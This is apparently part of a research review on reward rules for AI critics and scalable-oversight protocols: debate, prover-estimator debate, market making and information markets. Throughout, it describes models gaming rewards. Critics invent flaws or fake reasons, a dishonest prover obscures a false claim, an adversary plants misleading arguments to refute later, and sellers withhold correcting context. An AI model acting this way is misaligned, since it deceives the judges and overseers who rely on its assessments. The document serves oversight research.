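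Other recent work also combines several rewards. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward for turning a wrong answer right, a smaller reward for leaving a right answer alone, and the largest penalty for turning a right answer wrong. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), critics of AI-built web pages did better when rewarded for both correct verdicts and useful feedback than when rewarded for only one of them.

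### Right verdicts with invented reasons

A critic can correctly reject a flawed answer but cite a flaw that isn't there. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for matching an expert's grade. They realised that the model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade, even if it invented the reason.

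They therefore trained a second model on experts' assessments of such reviews to check whether the stated faults existed and justified the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by this model's score. The average quality of the reviews, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the same model supplied both the reward and the measurement, the grader may partly have learned to write reviews that this model scores highly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies more directly on people by comparing the errors a critic claims with errors that experts have marked.

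Shao and colleagues also rewarded a model for criticising its own proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it, the model had tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The new rule gives 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate, well-founded assessment. A model that has written a worthless proof earns nothing by calling it correct but up to 0.24 points by admitting that it failed. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1 point, so the model still has an incentive to solve the problem.

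### Zero-sum debate

These methods need answers or proofs that somebody has already graded, whereas debate is meant for work that nobody can easily grade. In *zero-sum* debate, one side's gain is the other's loss. The critic gains a point if the judge rejects the answer and loses one if the judge accepts it.

This rule gives the critic no reason to admit that an answer is sound. The careful critic in the example found nothing wrong with 75 answers, of which 70 were sound. Suppose the judge accepts every answer the critic doesn't criticise, but rejects 20% of answers when the critic invents a flaw. The critic loses 75 points by staying silent and only 45 by inventing a flaw in each answer. The invented flaws lead the judge to reject 14 more sound answers and one more flawed one.

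Invented flaws do harm only when the judge believes them, and the answering model can help the judge by rebutting them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. During debate training, its verdicts became much less reliable than the normal judge's. Letting the answering model reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, but in preliminary tests it made no difference to the normal one.

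Elasky and colleagues found a benefit from adding a critic, but their critics were free to agree with the answer and had not been trained to win. A critic trained under a zero-sum rule might behave quite differently.

### Prover-estimator debate

The answering model can also increase the work a critic must do to find flaws. In longer debates, the answering model splits its claim into smaller ones, the critic challenges one, and this repeats until the judge can check a claim directly. A dishonest model can split an easy question into claims so difficult that the critic cannot tell which one is false, even if both models know that one is. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

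*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw in an answer. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim behind the answer is true. The answering model, called the prover, must then pick one claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that any probability is wrong, and the estimator wins.

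Suppose an argument depends on 100 smaller claims all being true, and one is false. A critic that has to guess which claim is false has a 1% chance of being right. An estimator can instead give each claim a 99% probability of being true. If errors in the claims are independent, this gives the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right.

Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can also win on average against a dishonest prover, with little more computation than the prover uses. The main restriction is that the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. The argument with 100 claims would fail this test even if every claim were true, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Evidence that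 code works is more stable if it comes from many overlapping tests. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first full test of this protocol with reinforcement learning. Two copies of a small language model debated answers to questions about passages, often several thousand words long, and stronger models judged the final claims. The estimator trained in every round to match those judgments. The prover trained in every fifth round and was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

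Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 50%. That is a safe answer for an estimator that can't tell what is true. Its penalty was the square of its error, so answering 50% always incurred a penalty of 0.25, while giving a false claim a probability of 90% incurred 0.81. Two larger models showed no clear improvement either.

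Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The theory describes what happens when each side plays nearly as well as possible, but training improves a model only if its better attempts reliably earn more reward. When the prover splits claims badly, the verdict on the last claim is weak evidence about the original answer. The estimator then learns from noise, and the prover gets little useful feedback from the estimator's mistakes.

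This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just due to small models, yet their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and their debates were short. They did not test deliberately hidden flaws. Their abstract describes models that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting them. The experiment shows that these models failed to learn the protocol, but not whether capable models would defeat it.

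### Market making

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a rule that pays for moving a judge's opinion in either direction. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is correct, it works as follows:

1. A predictor model estimates what the judge will think at the end of the process, for example that the answer is 70% likely to be correct.
2. An adversary model makes the argument that will move the judge furthest from this prediction. If one argument would bring the judge down to 40% and another up to 80%, it earns more for the first.
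3. The predictor takes the argument into account and makes a new prediction, and the adversary argues again.
4. When the predictions stop changing, the process ends. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The adversary is rewarded for criticism when the prediction is too high and for a defence when the prediction is too low, so the reward rule itself doesn't favour approval. If no argument would change the judge's view, the adversary loses no reward by staying silent.

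The adversary must optimize only the reward for its next argument. If it optimized its total reward, it could earn more by releasing information in small pieces. It could also make a misleading argument that moves the judge by 30 points and then refute it to earn another 30, at least until the predictor learned to predict this. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to check that a model isn't planning several steps ahead than to check how far ahead it is planning.

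The most serious objection is that the rule rewards persuasive arguments whether or not they are true. Suppose a false argument moves the judge 40 points from the truth and the best rebuttal moves the judge back only 25. The predictions will settle 15 points from the truth, and the predictor will have correctly predicted the judge's final belief. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may convince people more than true ones. He suggests letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and inspect how they produced their arguments, so that it can earn a reward by exposing a lie. This helps only if the adversary can detect the lie and convince the judge that it is one.

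*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a simplified version with existing models. A model gave an answer and a probability, a second copy argued against it, and the first copy revised its answer up to nine times. Across five sets of factual and ethical questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models. For GPT and Llama models, it rose by about 1 to 5 points on four of the sets and fell by about 1 point on the fifth. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

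The experiment shows that an opposing argument often helps a model correct itself, but it doesn't test Hubinger's reward. The researchers asked the second copy to move the prediction but did not train it to do so, and the first copy acted as both predictor and judge. They compared final answers with first answers, so some of the gain may have come from extra attempts. The process also stopped when the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other, so 45%, 62% and 55% counted as agreement. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies argued in good faith and did not test deceptive arguments.

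### Recursive information markets

A judge who rewards an argument is in effect buying information, and a buyer can't easily tell what information is worth before reading it. One existing proposal lets an AI agent read the information and then decide whether its client should buy it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that sellers may still have a reason to leave out context that would correct a misleading impression.

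As a concrete version of the paper's example, suppose a buyer thinks a product has a 10% chance of failing within a year. A seller knows that the product failed a stress test, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, and that the test used an early prototype, which would then lower it to 20%. The paper's scoring rule is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Under this rule, the test result alone appears to improve the buyer's forecast by 0.31 points, while the result and the context together improve it by only 0.04. If the buyer pays for the apparent improvement, the seller earns more by leaving out the context, even though the buyer reads the information before paying.

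The proposed remedy lets the buyer's agent buy information about what it is offered, and then information about that information. The agent must also remember what it learned when it makes the final decision. In the paper's example, someone choosing a meal learns that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxin. If the agent uses the fact about boiling only to assess the warning and then forgets it, the person will settle for rice, which is less healthy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, for a perfectly rational buyer, their method does at least as well on average as any other in a broad class.

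They propose a related reward for training AI models, which generalises market making. Copies of a model take turns adding information until none can gain by adding more. The judge then uses everything said to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. In the stress-test example, the copy that reported only the test result would lose about 0.05 points, and the copy that supplied the context would gain 0.09. If the first copy mentioned both facts, it would gain 0.04 instead.

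True information can still go unreported if it is too hard to defend. Suppose a true criticism would improve a decision by 1 point, a misleading rebuttal is easy to make, and answering that rebuttal would use up 100 points. No copy of the AI will make the criticism, because another copy will rebut it and answering would lose far more than the criticism gains. The researchers describe this flaw themselves and hope to find a limit on the harm it can do. They have built a working information market but have not yet tested the reward by training a model.

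### Which rules remove the bias

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts on both sound and flawed work can remove a bias towards approval, provided that flawed work counts for enough of the reward and someone checks the critic's reasons. This approach has the best experimental support, but it requires work whose quality is already known. The critic may also learn to look only for the kinds of flaws it saw in training. CriticGPT, for example, learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs planted in its training code.

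Rewarding a critic for every objection, or for confirmed flaws with no penalty for unconfirmed ones, replaces the bias towards approval with false alarms. Zero-sum debate also produces false alarms when the judge believes invented flaws. In theory, prover-estimator debate should reject doubtful arguments, but nobody has yet successfully trained models to use it. Market making and recursive information markets favour neither approval nor rejection, but they preserve any mistake that further argument cannot correct. Peer prediction can also reward participants for making the same mistake.

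A developer could make debate less prone to false alarms by giving the critic zero points for agreeing with an answer, instead of taking a point away. If the critic gained a point for each successful objection and lost one for each failed objection, inventing a flaw would raise its expected score only if the judge believed it more than half the time. But the critic would also withhold any true criticism that the judge would probably reject.
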